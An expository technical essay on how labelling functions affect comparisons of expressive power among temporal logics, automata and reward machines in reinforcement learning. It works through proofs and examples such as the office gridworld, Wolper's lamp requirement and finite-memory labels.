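# When Labels Can Encode the Whole Requirement: What Makes Comparisons of Specification Languages Meaningful

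## Traces, labels and what it means to express a requirement

A specification language is a formalism for stating what an agent, such as a robot or a trained program, ought to do. Computer scientists developed one family, temporal logics, to verify hardware and software. Reward functions and reward machines, which are small automata, come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Temporal logics and reward machines usually refer to labels rather than to raw data such as pixels or joint angles. Labels are true-or-false facts, such as "the agent is at the office", attached to each step of a run. Code outside the language determines when each fact holds. Researchers often rank specification languages by expressive power, meaning the range of requirements each one can state. This ranking depends on the labels as well as the languages,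 and it disappears if the labels can encode the whole requirement.

### Environments, traces and labels

Most work on reinforcement learning models the environment as a Markov decision process: a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The usual definition also includes a reward function and a discount factor. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) usefully separate the objective from the environment to compare 17 kinds of objective on the same environments. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability based on the current state or, more generally, on the history.

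A trace is one complete run of agent and environment, an infinite sequence s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ … of states and actions. Step t of the trace is the transition (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the prefix up to step t is everything from s₀ to sₜ₊₁. Runs that stop fit the format too: let the last state repeat forever. A trace requirement is a set of traces, the acceptable ones. The set exists whether or not any language has a formula for it, so it makes sense to ask whether a given language can express it. (Many papers say "trajectory" for a trace and keep the word "trace" for a sequence of labels.)

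A labelling function L connects traces to a language. The designer picks a finite vocabulary P of labels, also known as atomic propositions, and L maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the subset of P that is true at that step. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, defines L this way. An earlier paper, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), lets labels depend only on the state. Labelling transitions makes it easier for a label to refer to an event such as a movement. Applying L to every transition in a trace gives an infinite sequence of label sets, called the word of the trace, and a temporal formula is evaluated on that word alone.

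Some arguments need the broadest definition of a label, which is any rule that assigns true or false to every step of every trace. The label's value at step t may then depend on the whole prefix, or even on later steps. Labels are usually defined more narrowly, as functions of (s, a, s′).

### Temporal logic, automata and rewards

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines labels with "not", "and", "or" and a few operators that refer to time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions, which come to this:

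- X φ holds at a step if φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Operators can be nested: GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, since after every step there is another at which it holds, and FG φ means that from some step on φ holds forever. The meaning of a formula also depends on how the designer builds the word. Tumova and colleagues add a letter to the word only when some label changes, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as an alternative. Under their main convention, "X kitchen" means that the robot is in the kitchen after the next label change, however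 long that takes. With one letter per step of the trace, the convention adopted above, it means that the robot is in the kitchen one step later.

A set of words is omega-regular if a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences can define it. The usual choice is a Büchi automaton, which has some states marked as accepting and accepts a word if some run on that word visits accepting states infinitely often. A two-state automaton can define GF dock by entering the accepting state whenever "dock" is true and the other state whenever it is false. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular set, but some omega-regular sets cannot be defined by any LTL formula. One example is the requirement that "dock" be true at every even-numbered step and may be true or false at odd ones, which a small automaton can define.

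Reward functions attach numbers to traces instead of verdicts. A Markov reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) that depends on the latest transition only. With a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1, the return of a trace is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so later rewards weigh less. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

A reward machine adds memory in the form of finitely many states of its own, one of which is the start state. At each step it reads the set of true labels, moves to a next state that depends on its current state and those labels, and outputs a reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A simple reward machine outputs a number determined by its state and the labels. The general kind outputs a whole reward function over transitions (s, a, s′), so it has access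 to the raw environment as well as the labels. It can therefore express any Markov reward with a single machine state, whatever the labels are. Because finding out what labels contribute requires looking at the simple kind, "reward machine" will mean that kind unless the text says otherwise.

### Six requirements

Six examples will serve throughout.

- ORDERED DELIVERY: the agent collects coffee before its first visit to the office, and it does make that visit.
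- BALANCED RETURNS: whenever a bell rings, the number of tools returned so far equals the number borrowed so far.
- ENDLESS DOCKING: the agent visits the dock infinitely often.
- AVERAGE UPTIME: the long-run fraction of working steps, taken as a lower limit, is at least one half.
- HIDDEN LEAK: the pump never runs while a certain valve leaks, and no sensor observes the valve.
- SECRECY: the visible behaviour of the system is the same whatever the secret is.

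With the labels coffee and office, ORDERED DELIVERY is the formula (¬office U coffee) ∧ F office. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) is too weak because it requires getting coffee and then visiting the office, but also allows an earlier office visit without coffee. Quartey (2026) makes the same point in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* about a robot that must visit a kitchen and then a fridge.

The formula GF dock expresses ENDLESS DOCKING. No such formula over the labels "borrow", "return" and "bell" expresses BALANCED RETURNS, because the difference between the number of borrows and the number of returns can grow without bound, and a finite automaton has too few states to track it.

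AVERAGE UPTIME needs the lower limit because the running fraction may never settle. If a machine works for 1 step, rests for 2, works for 4, rests for 8 and so on, the fraction keeps swinging between about one third and about two thirds. Its lower limit is one third, so the machine fails the requirement. In full, the requirement is that for every margin, however small, there is a step after which the running fraction never drops below one half by more than that margin. This has one more alternation of "for every" and "there is" than ENDLESS DOCKING, which puts it at a higher Borel level, which measures how many alternating limits it takes to build a set of traces.

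HIDDEN LEAK is trivial to write as a formula: G ¬(pump ∧ leak). The difficulty is in the label "leak". A label can refer to a fact that nobody can observe; Quartey defines a predicate as a Boolean function of the physical state, which may include unobserved quantities. But an agent or a monitor may not be able to use such a label.

SECRECY is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of traces that a system can produce, and is not itself a set of traces. No single trace violates it, because identifying a violation requires comparing what happens under one secret with what can happen under another.

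### The same machine with different labels

The office gridworld, a standard example in the reward-machine literature, shows how much labels matter. An agent moves through a floor plan one cell at a time. It picks up coffee or mail by stepping on the right cell and delivers it by stepping on the office cell. The environment's state records only the agent's position. The labels are "coffee", "mail" and "office", each true when the agent arrives at the corresponding cell.

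A reward machine with two working states and an end state handles ORDERED DELIVERY:

| Machine state | True label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | coffee | carrying | 0 |
| start | office | end | 0 |
| carrying | office | end | 1 |

In every other case the machine stays in its current state and outputs a reward of 0. A trace therefore has a positive return exactly when it meets the requirement.

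Suppose the task is to bring both coffee and mail to the office, in either order, with a reward of 1 at the delivery and 0 at every other step. Before the delivery, the agent may have picked up nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both. For any two of these histories, some continuation earns the reward after one but not the other. Going straight to the office earns it only after "both". Fetching mail and then going to the office earns it after "only coffee" but not after "nothing" or "only mail". Fetching coffee and then going to the office earns it after "only mail" but not after "nothing". A machine that is in the same state after two histories must give the same rewards for the same continuation, so the task needs four states before the final one. The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for this task in 2018 has five states, including the final one.

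Suppose the environment's state also records what is on the agent's tray, and the designer adds a label "loaded", which is true when the tray holds both items. Two working states are enough again. The machine moves from the start to the second state when "loaded" is true, and gives the reward at the office. The label now carries the information that previously required extra machine states. If the environment's state records only position, "loaded" is no longer a function of one transition. Computing it requires keeping track of the prefix, so it is a label only in the wide sense.

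Labels can also reduce what a language can express. Suppose a simpler detector reports the same label, "item", for coffee and mail. A trace where the agent fetches coffee and a trace where it fetches mail at the same step can then have the same word. No reward machine over these labels, however many states it has, can reward one trace and not the other, and no LTL formula can distinguish them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explicitly assumes that the labelling function preserves enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode.

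### Expressing a requirement, and comparing languages

Given an environment and a labelling L, a language expresses a trace requirement R under L if it has a specification that holds for the word of a trace exactly when that trace is in R. A formula that accepts every trace in R and also some traces outside R does not express R.

A reward specification gives each trace a numerical return, so we need a convention for deciding which returns satisfy a requirement, and one natural convention is to use a threshold. A reward specification then expresses R if, for some number c, the traces in R are exactly those with a return above c, or exactly those with a return of at least c. By this convention, the machine in the table expresses ORDERED DELIVERY with c = 0.

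ENDLESS DOCKING shows the convention at work in the other direction. Suppose the agent can always choose to dock or stay away, and a discounted reward machine picks out the right traces as those with a return above c. Because rewards are bounded and later ones are discounted, any trace with a return above c has a finite prefix that already guarantees a return above c. But no finite prefix can guarantee infinitely many visits to the dock. If the test is "at least c" instead, every trace that fails has a finite prefix that already guarantees failure, but no finite prefix can rule out infinitely many visits. So under these labels no discounted reward machine expresses the requirement. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 work, is concerned with this sort of case when it ranks reward machines below LTL on the grounds that they cannot express specifications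 over an infinite sequence.

Subramani and colleagues instead compare formalisms by how their objectives order policies from better to worse. They count formalism X as at least as expressive as Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ordering that Y can. The atomic propositions of their LTL formulas are the transitions (s, a, s′) themselves, so their labels are as fine as the usual form allows.

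For trace requirements, "A is at least as expressive as B" can mean two things, and the difference matters a great deal:

- Under a fixed labelling L, it means that A expresses under L every requirement that B expresses under L.
- Over a class of labellings, it means that whenever B expresses a requirement under some labelling in the class, A expresses it under some labelling in the class too, possibly a different one.

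If A is at least as expressive as B under each labelling in a class, then A is also at least as expressive as B over the class. The converse can fail, because a designer who can choose the labels can use them to make up for what the language lacks, as the label "loaded" did for the two-state machine.

The literature on reward machines contains both readings of their main limit, which is that they can tell histories apart only by regular patterns, meaning those a finite automaton can recognise. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues stated this limit for patterns over the vocabulary P, so it applies under a fixed labelling. Their example of what is out of reach was counting how often a proposition has been true. Their 2020 version stated the limit for patterns over transitions, so it applies across all labellings that read one transition at a time, and the example became counting visits to a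 state. If P has no label for mail, for instance, no reward machine over P can express "mail before office", even though it is an easy pattern over transitions. Neither version covers labels in the wide sense, where the labelling function could itself do the counting.

### Where labels come from

Designers have written most labelling functions by hand. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, count this as a main obstacle to using reward machines, since each environment and task needs its own function. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, describe a warehouse robot that must reach a particular box under a certain weight. One piece of code compares the robot's distance from the box with a radius, and another checks the box's ID and looks up its weight in an inventory database. They add that work with labelling functions has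 mostly treated them as a black box, so a reader who has the formula may still not know what it requires.

Models now do part of this work. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write both the reward machine and the Python code for its labels, and its framework allows any Boolean predicate as a label, including a query to another model. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) instead learns the labelling function from human-labelled trajectories.

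*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as the labelling function. In a simple grid world, the model's labels were right 99.6% of the time. In rendered scenes of a robot arm, they were right 74.6% of the time about whether a drawer was open and 59.0% of the time about whether a window was fully open. The window was open in 36.1% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. On the task of closing and locking both, agents succeeded in 53% of episodes with these labels and 97% with the true ones.

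For a third environment, in which the agent picks up coloured objects, Parac and colleagues gave the model every frame of an episode at once and asked when each object disappeared. In the prompt, they told the model to count an object as picked up if the agent had walked right up to it and the object was not visible in any later frame. Such a label depends on the future of the trace as well as its past. The agents themselves used a small network that was trained on those labels and takes two consecutive frames as input.

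## How one label can stand for any requirement

If each language may choose its own labels, including any label in the wide sense, all the usual languages are equal. The argument has three premises.

1. A language expresses a trace requirement R if some labelling and some formula of the language together pick out exactly the traces in R.
2. Any function that assigns true or false to every step of every trace is a label.
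3. For any label, the language has a formula that holds exactly when the label is true at the first step.

It follows that the language expresses every trace requirement, so any two languages that satisfy premise 3 tie.

Given R, premise 2 lets us make the label "ok" true at every step of each trace in R and false at every step of every other trace. The formula from premise 3 then holds for exactly the traces in R, so by premise 1 the language expresses R.

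Take ENDLESS DOCKING, which no discounted reward machine over the label "dock" can express. Let "ok" be true throughout a trace if the agent docks infinitely often in it, and false throughout otherwise. A machine with a single state, which outputs a reward of 1 when "ok" is true and 0 when it is false, gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) to the acceptable traces and 0 to the rest. A threshold of 0 separates them. The same machine expresses AVERAGE UPTIME or BALANCED RETURNS if the designer changes the code behind "ok". (SECRECY escapes, because it is not a set of traces.)

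LTL satisfies premise 3 because an atomic proposition is a formula by itself, as in the grammar in lecture notes from York University. The notes describe an atomic proposition as a "basic property", such as a variable being even, but the grammar does not restrict propositions to such properties. Much weaker languages also satisfy the premise. Since "ok" has the same value at every step of a trace, the formulas ok, G ok, F ok and GF ok all pick out the same traces, and a language with only one of them would tie with all of LTL.

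No designer would write specifications this way. But a definition of expressive power that allows it cannot rank languages, so at least one premise has to change.

### Choosing the labels before the requirement

Under Premise 1, the designer chooses the labels after seeing the requirement. The argument therefore proves that for every requirement there is a labelling under which the language expresses it. It does not prove that a single labelling works for all requirements, and for most languages none does.

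Suppose the labelling is fixed and the language has countably many formulas, so they can be listed as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. This is true of LTL over a finite vocabulary, since each formula is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Take any infinite list of distinct traces τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on. Let D be the set that contains τₙ exactly when φₙ does not hold for τₙ, and contains no other traces. Then D differs from each φₙ on the trace τₙ, so no formula expresses D. The designer can add a label for D, but the enlarged language still has countably many formulas, so the same construction produces another requirement that it cannot express.

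A countable language misses nearly all sets of traces if the agent always has at least two actions to choose from. There are then at least as many traces as real numbers, and more sets of traces than traces, but the language covers only countably many of these sets. Reward machines need a slightly different count because their rewards can be any real numbers, so there are uncountably many machines. Still, a machine with its discount and threshold is a finite table plus finitely many real numbers. There are only as many of those as real numbers, too few to cover every set of traces.

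Fixing the labels first prevents the collapse and still allows informative comparisons. With "dock" as the only label, a Büchi automaton can require docking at every even-numbered step but an LTL formula cannot, even though almost all requirements are inexpressible in either.

In practice, the labels often come after the requirement or together with it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* requires the labelling to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, which nobody can check without knowing the reward. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, go further and infer the labelling and the reward machine together from an agent's behaviour. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories.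 Each such pair becomes a constraint. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints, then looks for a labelling and a transition table that fit them all.

This is the order of choice that premise 1 allows, but the problem does not become trivial, because Shehab and colleagues let each label depend only on a single environment state. The finest such labelling gives every environment state its own label, and the machine has to store anything else the agent remembers. They prove that if the machine has at most u states, a solution that fits all histories of up to |S|u² steps also fits all longer ones. If labels could depend on the history, the machine would only have to copy the latest label into its state, and we would learn nothing about the task by inferring the machine's structure. The restriction on labels prevents this, so the order of choice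 does not matter in this case.

### Putting the history into the state

Premise 2 is much more permissive than the usual definition, in which a labelling function takes one transition (s, a, s′) as input. Under the usual definition, a label's value at the first step depends only on s₀, a₀ and s₁. The label "ok" is then not allowed unless the first transition determines whether the trace is acceptable, so the two-line proof fails. For instance, LTL still cannot express BALANCED RETURNS in an environment with finitely many states, because neither an LTL formula nor the state can keep the count.

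How much this restriction excludes depends on what the state records, which is also up to the designer. In the office gridworld, recording the contents of the tray was enough to turn "loaded" into a function of one transition. The extreme version is to record everything. Let the new state at time t be the whole history so far:

hₜ = s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₜ

Taking action a in state hₜ leads to the longer history hₜ a s′ with probability p(s′ | sₜ, a). This probability depends only on hₜ and a, so the new environment is also a Markov decision process. Its traces are the same as before, written more redundantly. But a function of the single transition (hₜ, a, hₜ₊₁) can now be any function of the prefix.

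When a task ends, its last state contains the entire run, so a label "ok" that becomes true when the run is over and was acceptable is a valid function of a single transition. The formula F ok can then express any requirement on finished runs, as can a one-state reward machine that gives a reward when "ok" is true. BALANCED RETURNS, which can concern runs that never end, becomes G(bell → balanced), where "balanced" compares the two counts in the current history.

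The ranking of reward machines above Markov rewards disappears as well. The prefix determines the reward a machine outputs at step t, so a Markov reward function on histories can output the same number. This holds even for a machine with infinitely many states, which could count visits to a state, unlike an ordinary reward machine. Reward machines already use a limited version of this approach. Parac and Ardon note that history-dependent rewards become Markovian over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) likewise describes the machine as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. The whole history provides enough memory for all such rewards.

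Labels that depend only on the history so far are not enough for requirements about the infinite future, because no history shows whether the agent will dock infinitely often. The argument that discounted reward machines cannot express ENDLESS DOCKING relied only on bounded rewards and discounting, so it also applies when the states are histories. A complete collapse on infinite traces requires labels that depend on the future.

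*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls learning policies over histories impractical, because histories can grow without limit. With four actions available at each step, there are more than a million possible histories of ten steps. An agent also never returns to the same history within a run, so it cannot go back and try a different action from it. These are good reasons not to train agents this way, but they do not make the comparison meaningful, because expressive power, as defined, does not depend on how practical learning is.

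Subramani and colleagues allow only finitely many states, which excludes histories of unlimited length. But if every run stops within 20 steps, there are only finitely many histories, so the construction is allowed. Their results still hold because their comparison requires a match in every environment, and a match in the environment built from histories does not remove a difference in the original one. The construction undermines comparisons that let the designer choose the state to suit the task. Restricting labels to single transitions is therefore informative only if the comparison also fixes what the state records.

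### Requirements that come in degrees

The collapse concerns yes-or-no requirements, because a formula gives each trace one of two values. Many objectives have more than two levels. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a machine gives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to the market and 1.1 for bringing platinum, so there are at least three grades of outcome if the agent may also bring nothing. Whatever the labels are, a formula gives at least two of any three traces the same truth value, so it cannot distinguish all three grades. This is also why LTL cannot reproduce some of the policy orderings that Subramani and colleagues obtain from Markov rewards.

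They do remove the differences among languages that output numbers. Let g be any function that gives each trace a grade between 0 and 1, and write the grade in binary as 0.d₁d₂d₃… . Let the label "digit" be true at step t if dₜ₊₁ is 1. A one-state reward machine with discount 1/2 that pays 1/2 whenever "digit" is true gives the trace a return of

½d₁ + ¼d₂ + ⅛d₃ + … = g

So the simplest possible reward machine, with one label, reproduces every bounded grading of traces, up to a change of scale.

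### The same collapse without labels

A requirement can also be hidden in parts of a specification other than its labels. Subramani and colleagues compare two formalisms that do not use labels. In the first, "functions from trajectories to reals", the designer assigns a number directly to each trace, and a policy's value is the expected number. This formalism is extremely general. An LTL formula is the special case in which the numbers are 0 and 1, and the return from a reward machine is another special case. In the second, "inner nonlinear Markov rewards", the designer chooses a Markov reward function, a discount and a wrapper function f from numbers to numbers. A policy's value is the expected value of f(G), where G is the discounted return of the trace.

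Subramani and colleagues prove that the two formalisms are equally expressive, even though the wrapped one reduces each trace to a single number before applying f. They choose the rewards and the discount so that no two traces have the same return, which makes G injective. Each return then identifies one trace, so f can map it to any number we want to assign to that trace. Wrapping several reward functions together therefore adds no expressive power over wrapping one.

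A small case shows how the encoding works. Suppose the reward is 1 at each step where the agent is at the dock and 0 at every other step, and the discount is 1/3. Take two reward sequences that first differ at step t, counting from 0. At that step, one of them gains 3⁻ᵗ on the other. The most the other can recover afterwards, by collecting a reward at every later step, is

3⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ + 3⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾ + … = ½ · 3⁻ᵗ

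It never catches up, so the two returns differ by at least half of 3⁻ᵗ.

The sequence can be recovered from the return one reward at a time. A sequence that starts with 0 has a return of at most 1/2, and one that starts with 1 has a return of at least 1, so the first reward is 1 exactly when the return is at least 1. Subtracting the first reward and multiplying the remainder by 3 gives the return from the next step onward, and the same test then gives the next reward. For example, a return of 10/9 means the first reward is 1, which leaves 1/9. Multiplying by 3 gives 1/3, so the next reward is 0. Multiplying by 3 again gives 1, so the next reward is 1 and all later rewards are 0. The agent was therefore at the dock only at steps 0 and 2.

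To express ENDLESS DOCKING, let f(x) be 1 if reading back x produces infinitely many 1s, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of f(G) is then the probability that the agent docks infinitely often. A threshold on the return could not express this requirement. For AVERAGE UPTIME, the agent instead receives the reward for working, and f computes the long-run fraction of 1s. As with the label "ok", the reward function contributes almost nothing, and the requirement is stated in a function that the formalism leaves unrestricted.

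The order of choice does not prevent the encoding here. The rewards and the discount depend only on the environment, so the designer can fix them before knowing the objective and choose only f afterwards. The counting argument does not rule it out either, because there are as many functions from numbers to numbers as there are sets of real numbers, enough to cover every set of traces.

The size of the discount matters. With a discount of 1/2, an agent that docks at step 0 and never again has a return of 1. An agent that docks at every step except step 0 has a return of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is also 1. The wrapper for ENDLESS DOCKING would have to map this return to 0 for the first agent's trace and to 1 for the second's.

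The encoding also fails for larger discounts. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) shows that, with two reward values and a discount below 1/2, at most one sequence produces any given return. From 1/2 upwards, every number between the smallest and largest possible returns is the return of some sequence. With rewards 0 and 1, some sequence therefore has return 1/γ, and putting a 0 in front of it gives a return of exactly 1, the same as a single reward at step 0. Using two other reward values only shifts and rescales all the returns, so the two corresponding sequences still have equal returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning often uses discounts close to 1, such as 0.99, for which the encoding is impossible.

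The discount has to be even smaller when there are more kinds of transition. The general proof gives each transition its own reward, with the rewards evenly spaced, and requires a discount below 1/n for n transitions. A grid of 100 cells with four deterministic moves from each cell has 400 possible transitions, so delaying a reward by one step would reduce its weight to less than 1/400 of what it was.

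The encoding also needs unlimited precision. Computers usually store real numbers in double precision, with 53 significant binary digits, so stored numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻⁵² apart. With the discount of 1/3, if two sequences both start with a reward of 1 and first differ at step t, their returns are at least ½ · 3⁻ᵗ apart. This gap exceeds 2⁻⁵² only up to t = 32. Even if the computer rounds only the final sum, two sequences are therefore guaranteed different stored returns only if they differ within the first 33 steps. For example, an agent that docks only at step 0 and one that docks at step 0 and then at every step from 40 onwards both have a stored return of exactly 1. In the grid with 400 transitions, the same calculation guarantees only about five steps.

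Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on infinite precision and arbitrarily complex wrappers, and suggest repeating the comparison under restrictions such as limited precision or a continuous wrapper. They add that, despite the theorem, it would be reasonable in many practical situations to rank functions from trajectories to reals strictly above wrapped Markov rewards.

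## Labels computed with finite memory

A label can encode a whole requirement only if the code behind it is powerful enough to evaluate that requirement. One way to restrict the code is to limit its memory. An ordinary labelling function reads one transition at a time and has a finite vocabulary P of base labels. A finite-memory label is an extra label that a finite automaton computes from these base labels. The automaton has a finite set Q of states, a start state, an update rule δ and an output rule o. At step t, the automaton is in some state q and reads the set σ of base labels that are true at that step. It outputs o(q, σ), which is the extra label's truth value at step t, and then moves to state δ(q, σ).

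If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the designer can give every transition its own base label, so the automaton in effect reads the trace. The label "loaded" from the office gridworld is a finite-memory label because four states are enough to record which of the two items the agent has picked up.

### A lamp and a clock

The earlier example of a requirement that LTL cannot express was that a label be true at every even-numbered step, whatever its value at odd ones. Take the label to be "lamp", true when a lamp is on. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no formula works and warned about a tempting near miss:

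lamp ∧ G(lamp → X ¬lamp) ∧ G(¬lamp → X lamp)

This formula forces the lamp off at odd steps, so it rejects a lamp that is always on.

To see that every other formula fails too, let wᵢ be the word in which the lamp is off at step i and on at all other steps. Removing the first step of wᵢ gives wᵢ₋₁. Wolper showed that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all the words wᵢ with i > n. The proof builds up the formula from its parts:

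- The formula "lamp" is true on every wᵢ with i > 0.
- If the parts of a formula each have a constant value on these words, so does any combination of them with "not", "and" or "or".
- X φ has the same value on wᵢ as φ has on wᵢ₋₁. Since φ contains only n − 1 occurrences of X, and i − 1 > n − 1, this value is constant.
- φ U ψ holds on wᵢ if ψ does, or if φ holds on wᵢ and φ U ψ holds on wᵢ₋₁. Both φ and ψ have constant values for i > n. If ψ is true, φ U ψ is true on all these words. If both are false, it is false on all of them. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value on wᵢ as on wᵢ₋₁, and therefore, going down one step at a time, the same value as on wₙ.

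F and G are abbreviations that use U, so this covers all of LTL. The lamp is off at an even step in one of wₙ₊₁ and wₙ₊₂ and at an odd step in the other, so only one meets the requirement. But a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on both.

One bit of memory solves the problem. Let the label "tick" be true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. A two-state automaton that changes state at every step, whatever the lamp does, computes this label. The requirement is then

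G(tick → lamp)

The clock supplies the kind of counting that LTL lacks. Cohen, Perrin and Pin prove in *On the expressive power of temporal logic* that, for finite words, LTL expresses exactly the aperiodic sets that a finite automaton can recognise. A set is aperiodic if, for some n, whether a block of steps occurs n times or n + 1 times in a row never affects whether a word is in the set. The lamp requirement breaks this condition because one more step changes even to odd.

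### LTL reaches every omega-regular set and no further

The clock is a special case of a general fact: LTL with finite-memory labels expresses exactly the omega-regular sets of words over P.

First, take any omega-regular set. A Büchi automaton for it may be nondeterministic, with several possible runs on the same word, so the prefix need not determine its state. But a theorem of McNaughton says that every omega-regular set also has a deterministic Muller automaton. This has exactly one run on each word, and it accepts if the set of states that the run visits infinitely often is on a given list M₁, …, Mₘ. For each state q, let the label "at q" be true when the automaton is in q. These are finite-memory labels. For each set Mᵢ on the list, write the formula that says

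- GF (at q) for every state q in Mᵢ, and
- ¬GF (at q) for every other state q.

Joining these m formulas with "or" gives a formula that expresses the original set. Its only temporal operator is the combination GF, so with finite-memory labels, this small fragment of LTL is as expressive as the whole language.

One label is often enough. If a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the set, the formula GF acc expresses the requirement, where the label "acc" is true in the automaton's accepting states and false elsewhere. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the documentation for Spot, a library of automata tools, classifies 55 LTL patterns, 52 of which have such an automaton. FG dock has no such automaton, so the general construction also needs ¬GF.

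For the converse, take an LTL formula over P and finite-memory labels c₁, …, cₖ. Some Büchi automaton B recognises the words that satisfy the formula, but B reads the extra labels as well as the base labels. We combine B and the k label automata into one automaton that reads only the base labels. At each step, it computes c₁, …, cₖ from the current states of the label automata and passes them to B with the base labels. It accepts when B does. Its number of states is at most the product of the sizes of its parts, so it is finite, and the formula defines an omega-regular set over P.

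Finite-memory labels therefore add nothing to Büchi automata but give LTL the expressive power it lacked. LTL is weaker under a fixed labelling, but the two are equally expressive over the class of finite-memory labellings. A similar difference disappears for finite runs. Camacho and colleagues point out that LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, cannot capture everything a finite automaton can, while another logic, LDLf, can. With finite-memory labels, LTLf can too, by checking whether "acc" is true at the last step.

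### Introducing the label inside the formula

Instead of asking outside code for a clock, a designer can define one within the logic. Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) adds formulas of the form ∃q φ. Such a formula is true of a word if there is some way to make q true or false at each step so that φ holds. Wolper wrote the lamp requirement in this style:

∃q ( q ∧ G(q → X ¬q) ∧ G(¬q → X q) ∧ G(q → lamp) )

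The first three parts leave only one possibility for q, which is the clock.

QPTL also expresses exactly the omega-regular sets. *Automata, Games and Verification* (Finkbeiner, 2011) gives, for any Büchi automaton, a formula that is true of a word if the automaton has an accepting run on it. The formula uses a quantified proposition "at s" for each state s. It requires that the first state is a start state, that each step follows one of the automaton's transitions, that the automaton is never in two states at once, and that it visits accepting states infinitely often.

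The standard translation in the other direction, from QPTL formulas to Büchi automata, uses projection to handle quantifiers. Suppose a Büchi automaton recognises the words that satisfy φ, where φ mentions q. Deleting q from the labels on its transitions gives an automaton for ∃q φ. When the new automaton reads a set σ of labels without q, it may follow any transition that the old one had for σ or for σ together with q. It therefore has an accepting run exactly when some choice of values for q makes the old automaton accept. Complementing the automaton handles negation, so repeating these steps translates any QPTL formula.

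A quantified proposition is not quite the same thing as a finite-memory label, because its values may depend on the future. In the formula

∃q ( F q ∧ G(q → (dock ∧ X q)) )

q has to become true at a step from which the agent docks forever, and no prefix shows that such a step has come. This is why Finkbeiner's formula works for nondeterministic automata while the Muller construction needs a deterministic one. Looking ahead in this way still does not lead outside the omega-regular sets. It does make the logic harder to use. Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable takes an amount of memory that is polynomial in its length, but Wolper notes that for the quantified logic no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the cost. He proposed a different extension of LTL, with operators built from grammars, partly because it avoids this increase.

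### Markov rewards with memory in the labels

A Markov reward here is a rule that sets the reward using only the labels true at the current step. With finite-memory labels, such rules can also produce exactly the same rewards as reward machines.

Given a reward machine, we can add a label "in u" for each machine state u, which is true when the machine is in u just before it reads the current step. The machine without its rewards is the automaton that computes these labels. If the machine gives a reward of ρ(u, σ) in state u when the base labels are σ, we can define a Markov reward that equals ρ(u, σ) when "in u" is true and the base labels are σ. The two then give the same reward at every step.

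Conversely, suppose a Markov reward reads finite-memory labels c₁, …, cₖ. A reward machine can give the same rewards if its state lists the current states of the k label automata. This list and the base labels determine which of c₁, …, cₖ are true, and so determine the reward. Because the rewards agree at every step of every trace, the returns agree for every discount, and so do the expected returns of every policy.

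Camacho and colleagues use a version of this second construction. They specify rewards as pairs (rₖ : φₖ), and the agent receives rₖ at each step where the history so far satisfies φₖ. If a finite automaton recognises φₖ, then "the history so far satisfies φₖ" is a finite-memory label, and the total reward at each step is the sum of the rₖ whose labels are true. They run the automata side by side to get a reward machine, which has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states if the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states.

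No discounted Markov reward can express ORDERED DELIVERY using only the base labels "coffee" and "office", assuming that the agent can wait as long as it likes before doing anything. Let a be the reward at a coffee step, b the reward at an office step, and 0 the reward at every other step. (We can assume the 0 because subtracting a constant from all three rewards shifts every return by the same amount.) A trace where the agent does nothing has return 0 and must fail. A delivery has return γⁱa + γʲb, where i and j are the steps of the pickup and the office visit, and this is arbitrarily close to 0 if both happen late enough. So the threshold must be 0, with acceptable traces strictly above it. Getting coffee and never visiting the office must fail, so a is at most 0. Visiting the office without coffee must also fail, so b is at most 0. But then no delivery has a positive return.

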